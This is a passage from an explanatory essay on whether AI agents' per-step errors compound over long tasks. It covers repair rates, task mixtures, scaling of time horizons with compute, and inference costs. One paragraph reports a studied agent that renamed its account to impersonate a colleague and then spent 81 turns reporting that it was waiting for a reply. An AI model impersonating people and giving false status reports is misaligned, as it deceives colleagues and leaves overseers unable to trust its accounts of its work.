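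The other disagreement is about whether a system can recover from an error. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system that has gone off track has some chance of returning at each step. He argues that if this alternative fits real success rates better, the important difference is between language models with and without a program that checks their work, and it would not follow that autoregressive models should be abandoned.

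Developers can also make a system more accurate without changing the language model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A system would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of finishing. The system in the paper sampled several answers for each move and chose among them by vote. LeCun could reasonably call this a redesign, although the model still generated one token at a time. The method suits puzzles in which each step has a definite right answer that most of the samples find, because voting selects a wrong answer when most of the samples make the same mistake.

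## The case that steps do not fail independently

Some researchers doubt that the product rule describes how AI models fail on long tasks. LeCun's pessimistic calculation and the optimistic one by Sinha and colleagues both start from that rule, so if the doubts are justified, neither calculation is reliable.

Chen and colleagues, who treat the rule as a null model, list several ways real agents depart from it. Coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail, and their failures cluster at a particular stage of a task, whereas independent errors would come without warning and could occur at any stage. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered, and these had no clear connection with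 how full the model's context was. Chen and colleagues conclude that if errors aren't independent, runs will probably split into those that go well and those that go badly wrong, rather than show a gentler decline. They say nobody can yet reliably predict what makes a run switch from one to the other.

The right replacement for the product rule depends on which of its assumptions fails. The examples below use invented error rates to show how much each assumption matters.

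### When agents repair their mistakes

Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and an agent that has gone wrong puts things right with probability 50% at each step. If e is the error rate and r the repair rate, the chance that the work is in a correct state settles at

r / (r + e)

which here is 0.5 / 0.51, or about 98%. The chance reaches that level within a few steps and stays there, whether the task has 50 steps or 50,000. The product rule gives 0.7% after 500 steps. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the product rule gives the chance of a run with no mistakes at all. Nearly every 500-step run contains a mistake, and the average run contains about five, but in 98% of runs the work is correct at the end.

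Proposition 1 fails in this case. At a success threshold of 50% or 80%, the agent has no maximum task length. At 99%, its horizon is a single step, the same as under the product rule. Higher step accuracy still helps, but doubling the repair rate raises the settled level exactly as much as halving the error rate, because the level depends only on the ratio of r to e. The optimists could then be right that long tasks are coming within reach, but not for the reason they give. The skill to improve would be noticing and repairing mistakes, which single-question tests don't measure.

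Real agents repair many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. Agents repaired 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. On one set of desktop and browser tasks, three models repaired between 46% and 66% of their errors. On a separate set of web tasks, a fourth model repaired only 33%.

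The other half of the errors remained when the recordings ended, whereas the agent in the invented example eventually repairs every error. If every unrepaired error ruined its task, an agent with 99% step accuracy and the average repair record in this study would have a 50% horizon of about 143 steps, instead of 69 without repair. Repair would extend the horizon but not remove the limit. A weaker model would gain less. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later repaired only 18.7% of its erroneous steps on tasks that involved a series of tool calls. At that rate, the same calculation gives a horizon of about 85 steps.

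In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents to learn why agents fail to repair their mistakes. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. Some agents responded to signs of trouble, usually with a new plan or another try, but no response fully removed the error. They typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief.

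The same paper describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, so its accuracy on those turns hardly matters. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures don't measure how often agents recover overall. They also used an AI model to annotate the runs, and no human checked its labels. But if the figures are roughly right, many of these agents already had the information they needed to recover.

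### When only a few mistakes matter

Some mistakes do no harm even if nobody repairs them. Suppose only one mistake in ten is fatal. A model with 99% step accuracy then makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of steps, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 693.

The optimists' formula still holds if the fatal error rate replaces the ordinary one, and halving the fatal error rate still doubles the horizon. But a short test that counts all mistakes equally can rank models incorrectly. Suppose a second model has 99.5% step accuracy, so it makes half as many mistakes as the first. If one in four of its mistakes is fatal, its horizon is about 554 steps, which is shorter than the first model's.

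Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a stronger claim about the tokens in LeCun's argument. They distinguish *key tokens*, such as those that state a fact or mark a logical connection, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. If a text of n tokens contains k key tokens, and the error rates are a for key tokens and b for the others, then

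P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The researchers expect b to approach zero as the model gets more context. The chance of a correct answer would then depend on the number of key tokens and hardly at all on total length. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context.

How much this helps depends on how k grows. In the table, the assumed error rate is 1% on key tokens and zero on the others.

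| Number of key tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| 30 at first, then 10 more for each tenfold increase in length | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| Never more than 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The first row shows that the 9% measurement doesn't refute LeCun by itself. If key tokens are a constant share of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues' argument works only if k grows more slowly than the text, which they offer as a hypothesis. They suggest that even a book-length argument requires a limited number of critical decisions. They also cite a method that compresses 99% of a model's context with little loss of accuracy, but this is evidence about how much a model needs to remember. A model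 could need to remember very little and still have many chances to go wrong.

Another part of their case seems mistaken. Majority voting over several answers improves accuracy on mathematics problems, and they argue that independent errors could not explain this, because several samples would just give several failures. But voting works best when the samples make different mistakes, as we would expect them to if their errors were independent.

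The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on a single benchmark, so its curves illustrate an argument and are not fitted to data. It still gives a good reason to doubt that every token carries the same risk, as LeCun's formula assumes. It gives less reason for optimism about agents, because a month-long job probably involves more critical decisions than an hour-long one.

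### When some tasks are harder than others

Step accuracy is usually an average over many tasks, and the average can mislead even if steps are independent within each task. Suppose a model has a 0.1% step error rate on half its tasks and 5% on the other half. At 100 steps, it completes 90% of the easier tasks and fewer than 1% of the harder ones, for an overall success rate of 46%. At 400 steps, the overall rate is still 34%, but a single error rate fitted to the 46% would predict 4%.

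The model fails on 2.55% of first steps, but in runs that have completed 100 steps without failing, the failure rate is only about 0.13% per step. The rate drops even though the model hasn't improved, because by then nearly all the runs on harder tasks have failed and almost all the remaining runs are on easy tasks.

This case offers some support for the optimists' view of short tests and some evidence against their formula. If developers halve the error rate on the harder tasks, the average error rate on a short test falls by almost half, from 2.55% to 1.30%, but success at 400 steps stays at 34%. If they halve the error rate on the easier tasks, the short-test score barely changes, but success at 400 steps rises to 41%. So short tests can miss progress on long tasks or show progress that doesn't carry over to them, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which kind of progress a model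 has made.

The choice of success threshold also matters more in a mixed set of tasks. Under the product rule, the 50% horizon is always about three times the 80% horizon. Here the model's horizon is about 56 steps at 50% and 9 at 80%, a ratio of about six. This strengthens Marcus's complaint that a 50% time horizon is a poor guide to reliable performance, because the ratio depends on the mixture of tasks.

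Longer tasks may also require different abilities. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 agent runs on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks, and varied how many actions each task required. As the tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate. In one of their examples, an agent reliably moves a single block but fails completely when a task requires three steps in sequence. They describe such failures as small errors compounding, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an agent with 90% accuracy on single steps should complete three in a row 73% of the time. The three-step task probably needs an ability, such as keeping track of a plan, that the one-step task doesn't test.

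### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

According to figures that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, the programming agent SWE-agent eventually succeeded with 90.5% of the edits it attempted, but with only 57.2% once a try had failed. A failed try might have made the next one more likely to fail, perhaps by leaving confusing material in the agent's context. Or the difficult edits might have been the ones that failed first, as in the mixed set of tasks above. The two percentages can't distinguish between these explanations. To test them, researchers have to change the agent's history while keeping the task the same, as Sinha and colleagues did when they found that some models make more mistakes if their context contains earlier mistakes.

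If mistakes cause further mistakes, an agent gains less from being able to survive them. Suppose the agent with a 1% error rate, for which one mistake in ten is fatal, adds one percentage point to its error rate with every mistake it survives. Its 50% horizon falls from 693 steps to about 240. The chance of a run with no mistakes doesn't change, because the error rate rises only after a mistake. The effect is therefore greatest on long jobs where few mistakes are fatal, since the agent has time to make several.

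The risk of error can also rise during a long run before any mistake is visible. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small inaccuracies build up in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how earlier tokens influence the next one, and that the model writes a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, which they interpret as a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on various repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic, though they found some deviations. They offer this explanation as an alternative to the claim by Shojaee and colleagues that reasoning collapses on long puzzles.

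*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks falls faster than the product rule predicts. Accuracy typically dropped sharply at lengths between about 10 and 300, far too short for the model to have run out of context. The paper uses a type of equation from physics in which getting one position right or wrong changes the chance of getting every other position right. If those effects are set to zero, the equation reduces to the product rule. The paper says that the design of language models inspired the equation but does not imply it, so a good fit would not show that errors spread this way.

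A rising error rate weakens the optimists' conclusion but doesn't reverse it. If the error rate starts at 0.01% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, the model completes 60% of 100-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks, whereas the product rule, fitted at 100 steps, would predict 36% for the longer tasks. The model's 50% horizon is about 117 steps. Halving the error rate at every step extends the horizon to about 166 steps, which is 42% longer rather than double. The horizon can still grow without limit, but to double it, developers would have to cut the error rate at every step to about a quarter of its original value.

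A system's design can prevent this. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that the Tower of Hanoi system that chose each move by vote had a stable error rate per move as the number of discs increased. Small models without a reasoning phase made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. So the product rule can be a good approximation for one system and a poor one for another, even if both use the same language model.

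### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that agents may eventually improve faster than a steady doubling of the time horizon would suggest. It notes that people don't seem to have a maximum task length in the way AI models do. A programmer is good or bad at short and long programs alike. People manage large projects by dividing them into smaller ones, learning what they need and regrouping when something fails. An agent that acquired these general skills could apply them at any length. Going from one second to one day should therefore take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, even though both are similar proportional increases.

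The group's later essay, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, includes noticing and correcting mistakes among these skills. The repair model shows how getting better at this could produce very rapid growth. The agent below has a constant 1% error rate, and only its chance of repairing a mistake at each step changes.

| Repair rate per step | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|
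| 0% | 22 steps |
| 1% | 25 steps |
| 2% | 30 steps |
| 3% | 39 steps |
| 3.9% | 77 steps |
| 4% | no limit |

The first few improvements add only a few steps each. At a 4% repair rate, the chance that the work is correct never falls below 80%, however long the task, so the horizon becomes infinite. The essay describes a curve like this, where success falls as tasks get longer but levels off above 80%, as one of the more likely possibilities for an AI system much better than people at coding.

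The group also argues from the definition of the time horizon. If an AI system could do every task that human experts can, however long, its time horizon would be infinite. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so growth would have to speed up before anyone could build such a system. METR's researchers made the same point in their original paper. The LessWrong essay *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* replies that this begs the question, since one could equally conclude that the current path doesn't lead to such a system. Its author also doubts that general skills carry over from short to long tasks for AI as they do for people. Someone who does well in a week's work trial will probably do well in the job, but AI models can already pass many work trials for jobs they can't do. (The author still finds faster-than-exponential growth plausible.)

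A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to how the group turned its argument into a forecast. In one version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. These doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at fifteen minutes or a nanosecond. The group answered that a model with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer first doubling time, because the pace depends on how capable the models already are.

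That is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but the forecast is still very sensitive to the 10%. Changing it to 8%, the median in the group's later model, moves the forecast from 45 months to 56. METR's data could not settle the matter when titotal wrote in June 2025. Two curves fitted its eleven data points about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The group agrees that the recent speed-up is not strong evidence and says it relies more on the conceptual arguments.

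Those arguments are stronger for mistakes that an agent can undo. If nine in ten of the mistakes made by the agent with a 1% error rate are repairable, with a 50% chance of repair at each step, and the rest are permanent, its 50% horizon is finite again, at just under 700 steps. Getting better at repairing the repairable mistakes would barely extend that horizon. The product rule still applies to irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, so the agent would have to make fewer of them to complete much longer tasks.

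## The case that returns diminish on one scale and not on another

Halving a small step error rate barely changes a short-test score but doubles the horizon, so whether returns are diminishing may depend on the scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the question of whether companies that spend more on training every year will pull further ahead of developers with a small fixed budget. It finds that the gap between the same two models can shrink on one scale and grow on another.

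In their example, two software engineers use AI agents. One checks the agent's code each time it has done work that would take a human a few hours, and wants as much of that code as possible to be right. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable failure rate. The success rate within a fixed interval can't exceed 100%, so the engineer who checks often will see less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The engineer who delegates long tasks will keep seeing a difference, because task length has no maximum.

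### Meek and mighty metrics

A developer with a fixed budget still makes progress because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Fogelson and colleagues assume that these shared improvements multiply its *effective compute* (the amount of training calculation, adjusted for the efficiency of the method) by a factor a each year. A frontier developer gets the same improvements and also spends more each year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, b. They estimate that a is about 3.8 and b is about 11, so on a logarithmic scale the fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows about 55% as fast.

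Let P(C) be a model's performance on some metric when its effective compute is C. The metric is *meek* if, for any such a and b and any starting point C₀,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0

as the number of years, t, increases. It is *mighty* if the gap does not close. (The names come from the biblical line about the meek inheriting the earth.)

The main theorem is that every metric with an upper limit is meek, provided that extra compute never lowers the score. This is because a score that never falls and has an upper limit must settle at some value as compute grows. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so their scores settle at the same value, though the richer developer's score does so sooner.

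A metric without an upper limit can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. For metrics that grow in a regular way, the dividing line between meek and mighty is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Squaring the compute of a training run, from 10²⁶ to 10⁵² operations, would raise log log C only from about 4.1 to 4.8. Horizon length is mighty if errors keep falling as a power of compute, because it then grows much faster than log log C.

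The table uses invented error rates to show both kinds of metric. Two models start with 90% step accuracy, and the error rate halves every year for the frontier model and every two years for the cheaper one.

| Year | Frontier accuracy | Cheaper model's accuracy | Gap in points | Frontier horizon at 50% | Cheaper model's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 7 steps | 7 steps |
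| 2 | 97.5% | 95% | 2.5 | 27 steps | 14 steps |
| 4 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 1.9 | 111 steps | 27 steps |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 1.1 | 443 steps | 55 steps |
| 8 | 99.96% | 99.4% | 0.6 | 1,774 steps | 111 steps |

The gap in accuracy widens for two years before it starts to close. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap follows this pattern on every meek metric that has one, and that convergence may take a long time. They illustrate this with a stylised projection of METR's data to 2040, in which the frontier's lead in time horizon keeps growing, while its lead in success rate on tasks of four minutes, one hour or four hours rises and then falls.

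### Which scale matters

The theorem doesn't settle which metric people should care about. Fogelson and colleagues use chess as an example. A program's win rate against human players can't exceed 100%, and any smartphone can now beat a world champion, so more computing power is worth nothing to someone who only wants to beat people, though it may still be worth a lot to someone who wants to beat other programs. When the best model takes the whole prize, even a tiny lead on a bounded metric would be enough to win it.

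The choice of scale also affects policy. If an AI system becomes dangerous once it can reliably guide a novice through a particular procedure, restricting a rival's access to chips only delays the danger, because cheaper models will eventually reach the same reliability. If the danger keeps growing as systems become able to carry out longer operations, the restriction could preserve a lasting gap.

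In practice, the difference between the two engineers may shrink. As agents improve, an engineer who checks every few hours will find fewer mistakes and have reason to check less often, so task length will start to matter to that engineer too. But a metric with no upper limit is useful only while there are longer jobs worth doing. If a firm's longest job has 500 steps, its success rate on that job can't exceed 100%, and a horizon of 100,000 steps is worth little more to the firm than one of 50,000.

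### What it costs to halve the error rate

The comparison so far assumes that error rates keep falling, which costs money. Developers first train a language model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln q. Researchers have found that average loss falls roughly as a power of training compute:

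L = A / C^α

Here A is a constant and the exponent α determines how quickly extra compute pays off. Fogelson and colleagues connect this to accuracy by treating e^(−L) as the chance of getting one token right. If a step takes T tokens and their errors are independent, then

p = e^(−LT)

When LT is small, the step error rate is close to LT. Halving the error rate therefore means halving the loss. Since horizon length is roughly 0.69 divided by the step error rate, it grows as a power of compute with the same exponent:

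H ≈ (0.69 / AT) × C^α

Doubling the horizon takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or roughly 90 times as much with the exponent from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of scaling. For example, a model with a loss of 0.001 on each of the ten tokens in a step makes an error on about 1% of steps and has a horizon of 69 steps. A horizon of 138 steps would take 90 times as much training compute, and a horizon of 277 steps would take 8,100 times as much.

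Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes about 2.8 years, a calculation that Fogelson and colleagues don't make. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold a year, gives between 2.5 and 3.2 years. Measured time horizons have doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently. At the more recent rate, they would grow more than 300-fold in 2.8 years.

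To double the horizon every four months by reducing loss alone, developers would have to increase training compute about 700,000-fold each year. Under this model, extra compute that acts only by reducing loss explains very little of the measured growth. The paper's projection assumes METR's seven-month doubling time, but its own estimates of effective compute, combined with the 90-fold figure, would give a doubling time of about 22 months.

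### Is the price even higher?

The computational scientist Peter Coveney and the physicist Sauro Succi think that improving accuracy through scale takes too many resources to be practical. In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), they start from a 2020 scaling study by OpenAI and adopt an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous. Cutting the error tenfold would then take ten billion times the resources, or 10²⁰ times with the study's exponent for compute, 0.05. They compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, a random-sampling method that scientists already regard as slow to converge, where a tenfold cut takes only 100 times the work.

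The "wall" in their title refers to how hard it is to improve the models further. They write that a wall in the strict sense would be a point where more resources made results worse, and they accept that language models haven't reached one. They consider that question marginal when each improvement takes so many resources.

They also admit that loss differs from error. A slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm, especially in intermediate reasoning that the model can revise. They limit their argument to ordinary language models, and say that loss is an even weaker guide to the performance of reasoning models. This limitation is serious because reasoning models are the ones whose time horizons have grown so quickly. It applies equally to the 90-fold figure.

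The exponents differ partly because some loss is unavoidable. Nobody could know whether a letter that begins "Dear" will continue with "Sir" or "Anna". Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable. Halving the avoidable part reduces the total only to 1.85, so a formula fitted to the total shows slow progress. Fogelson and colleagues count only the avoidable part. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply to critics who make this correction. They argue that the unavoidable part dominates at the scale of modern training, so the small exponent is the one that matters in practice. With that exponent, halving the loss would take 1,024 times the resources.

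Returns do diminish when measured by total loss, but total loss is probably the wrong measure of step accuracy. If a model writes "Dear Anna" where the original text had "Dear Sir", the loss goes up even though the model may not have made a mistake. Fogelson and colleagues remove the unpredictable part of the loss, which gives a better estimate of how errors fall.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its size or design. If so, some real errors are unavoidable and horizon length also has an upper limit, which would make it a meek metric after all by the theorem of Fogelson and colleagues. Their classification of horizon length therefore depends on errors continuing to fall towards zero. Using a power law assumes this, but nobody has shown it.

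### Compute and the measured time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares compute with time horizon directly, rather than through loss, in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The developers of each family trained models of several sizes in much the same way, so differences in time horizon within a family should mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, the relation was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. Its slope was about 0.454 after a correction for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and training data.

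With that exponent, doubling the time horizon takes only 4.6 times the compute. The next table compares the estimates. Its last three rows assume that errors fall in proportion to loss and that horizon length is inversely proportional to the error rate.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Compute to double the horizon | Compute for ten times the horizon | Time per doubling if compute grows fivefold a year |
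|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizon | 0.454 | 4.6 times | 160 times | 11 months |
| Fogelson and colleagues, avoidable loss | 0.154 | 90 times | 3 million times | 2.8 years |
| Succi and colleagues, total loss | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 4.3 years |
| Coveney and Succi, total loss against compute | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times | 8.6 years |

If both of the top two exponents are right, halving the avoidable loss multiplies the time horizon by nearly eight, not two. Larger models might also plan better or repair more of their mistakes, or the errors that ruin whole tasks might fall faster than errors on the average token. But the evidence for 0.454 is limited. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they tested the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. They also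 saw some sign that returns level off at the top of the range, and they don't regard the result as decisive. The result still suggests that the argument from loss understates how much more compute lengthens the time horizon.

Their forecasts also assume that progress in training methods depends on the compute available for experiments. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and under this assumption, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Accounting for the work of human researchers lowers the predicted reduction only from 50% to about 45%. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption rules out a future in which AI systems speed up research without more compute.

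They then applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success thresholds because models reach them later, after compute growth has slowed. If returns to compute also diminish, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% rises from two years to seven. Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend behind these forecasts, so the dates may well be too late, but that wouldn't make the warning about compute wrong. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely.

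### What else could lengthen the horizon

Even with the most favourable exponent, growth in compute alone would double time horizons every 11 months, so something else must have contributed. Better training methods are an obvious candidate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that they multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year, on top of fivefold yearly growth in raw compute. Together, these give a doubling time of about six months, close to the long-run trend. This agreement is expected, because they calculated the 3.5 from the growth in time horizons that raw compute didn't explain.

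A four-month doubling time would require training methods to improve about 20-fold a year. That is well above the central estimate but within its 95% range of about 2 to 37. If each doubling takes 90 times as much compute, even a 37-fold yearly improvement would leave the doubling time at about ten months. So either the measured growth did not come mainly from lower loss, or the argument linking loss to errors is badly wrong.

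Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can teach a model to use tools, check results or keep to a plan without necessarily improving its prediction of ordinary text. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on tasks that required the same reasoning but different numbers of actions. Greater length alone made training unstable, because the agent rarely happened to succeed and it was hard to identify which of its many actions had led to success.

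The remedy was to shorten the tasks, either by bundling several actions into one or by dividing the goal into subgoals. This worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, and agents trained on shorter versions often managed longer ones without further training. Bundling can let an agent complete longer tasks even if its accuracy per action stays the same, because an agent that needs 50 actions instead of 100 has half as many chances to go wrong. A developer might get this gain with far less than 90 times the compute.

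Some evidence also suggests that the recent acceleration had causes other than compute. According to the website Globaia's summary of a METR analysis, Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason. METR guesses that help from AI in research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The twofold estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

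### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, gives a different account of how much work reliability takes. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it a "march of nines", in which each additional nine, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He recalled taking a perfect demonstration drive in a Waymo car in about 2014 and thinking the technology was very close, but more than a decade later he did not consider the job finished. He expects a similar gap between demonstration and product in software where a mistake could leak millions of people's personal data.

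Combined with the horizon formula, this is surprisingly optimistic, though Karpathy offers it as a reason for patience and people usually quote it that way. If every nine takes the same amount of work and a team works at a constant rate, the error rate falls tenfold at regular intervals and the horizon grows exponentially. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there. That would mean errors halved every six to nine months, which is about the pace of METR's long-run trend. It would also mean that going from 90% to 99.999% takes seven to ten years, so a product that needs five nines could still be years away even while its horizon kept doubling at that pace.

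Each of Karpathy's nines took the same amount of work, but if nines come only from training compute and lower loss, the Chinchilla exponent implies that each one multiplies the total compute required by about three million. The difference may be that his engineers were finding particular situations that the car handled badly and fixing them, which can take far fewer resources than making a general model better at everything. He was speaking loosely about a single project, though, and the later nines could be harder if the remaining failures are rarer and have less in common.

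### The cost of running an agent

Training is only part of the cost, since a developer trains a model once but someone pays every time an agent attempts a task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated what agents cost per hour of human work they replace by dividing the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by the time the task takes a person. This hourly cost would stay constant if longer tasks only needed proportionally more steps.

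Ord read his figures off a METR chart of spending against time horizon for several models. The curves flatten, so spending more on running the same model eventually stops lengthening the tasks it can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, about the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. A task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. It still failed half the time at that length, so retrying until it succeeded would cost about double.

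Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that rising spending on each attempt accounts for part of METR's trend. He acknowledges that the chart covered few models, that its prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high, and that he did not plot costs against release dates.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that such costs don't last. Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, whereas the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, reaching about 27% took 43 million tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell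 about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may overstate what small, cheap models can do and that costs could fall more slowly in future.

The two findings are compatible. If costs fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, GPT-5's $240 task would cost between $24 and $48 a year later, well below the cost of hiring an engineer. The longest tasks an agent can do would be expensive when they first became possible, but tasks of any fixed length would soon become cheap. Employers would start using agents for tasks of a given length about a year after METR's chart shows that agents can do them. The delay would be longer if each new generation of agents costs more per hour than the last on the longest tasks it can do.

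## Does accuracy per step hold up over a long task?

Researchers can test the independent-step model by measuring how often an AI model gets one step right, applying the product rule, and comparing the result with how often the AI model finishes the task. Two groups have published the figures needed for this comparison, and the rule's predictions were wrong in opposite directions. In a simple bookkeeping exercise by Sinha and colleagues, models finished far less often than the rule predicted from their accuracy on the first step. On a benchmark of software chores from the company Postman, agents finished about twice as often as the rule predicted.

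### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word. The model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, the correct reply is −7.

The exercise tests execution alone. The researchers choose the words, so the model has nothing to plan, and the dictionary is in its context, so it needs no outside knowledge. They ran the exercise 100 times on each of seven open models. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and three from Google's Gemma3 family, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to reply with the total without writing out any reasoning first.

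All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A constant step accuracy of 99% would have given it an 86% chance of reaching that turn without a mistake. A hundred first steps are too few to tell 99% from 97%, but even 97% would have given it a 63% chance. A 50% chance requires an average accuracy of about 95.5% over those turns, so the model's accuracy probably fell soon after the start.

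Most of the models had similar accuracy on the first step, but larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains from size showed no sign of shrinking. Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a formula to this trend because they had at most four sizes from any one model family.

The researchers then tested the parts of the step separately. Models could look up numbers, or add pairs of numbers, almost perfectly over long runs. When they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the total up to date, particularly while doing something else.

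In roughly 10% of samples, and more for Qwen3-8B, the model failed by breaking the required answer format. Qwen3-8B tended to write out a sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the answer space, which the researchers counted as an error because they had forbidden any working. Few people would impose that rule on a long job, so the 15 turns are a poor guide to how far models can get, but the experiment is still a good way to study how they go wrong.

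### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline. Models may do worse simply because the conversation gets longer, or because it contains more of their own wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. In an ordinary run, length and mistakes usually increase together.

To separate the effects of conversation length and past mistakes, the researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with prepared ones in the same format, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct and the model still does worse than it did at turn 1, the length of the conversation must be responsible. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong replies rises, the mistakes caused the extra drop, because the length hasn't changed.

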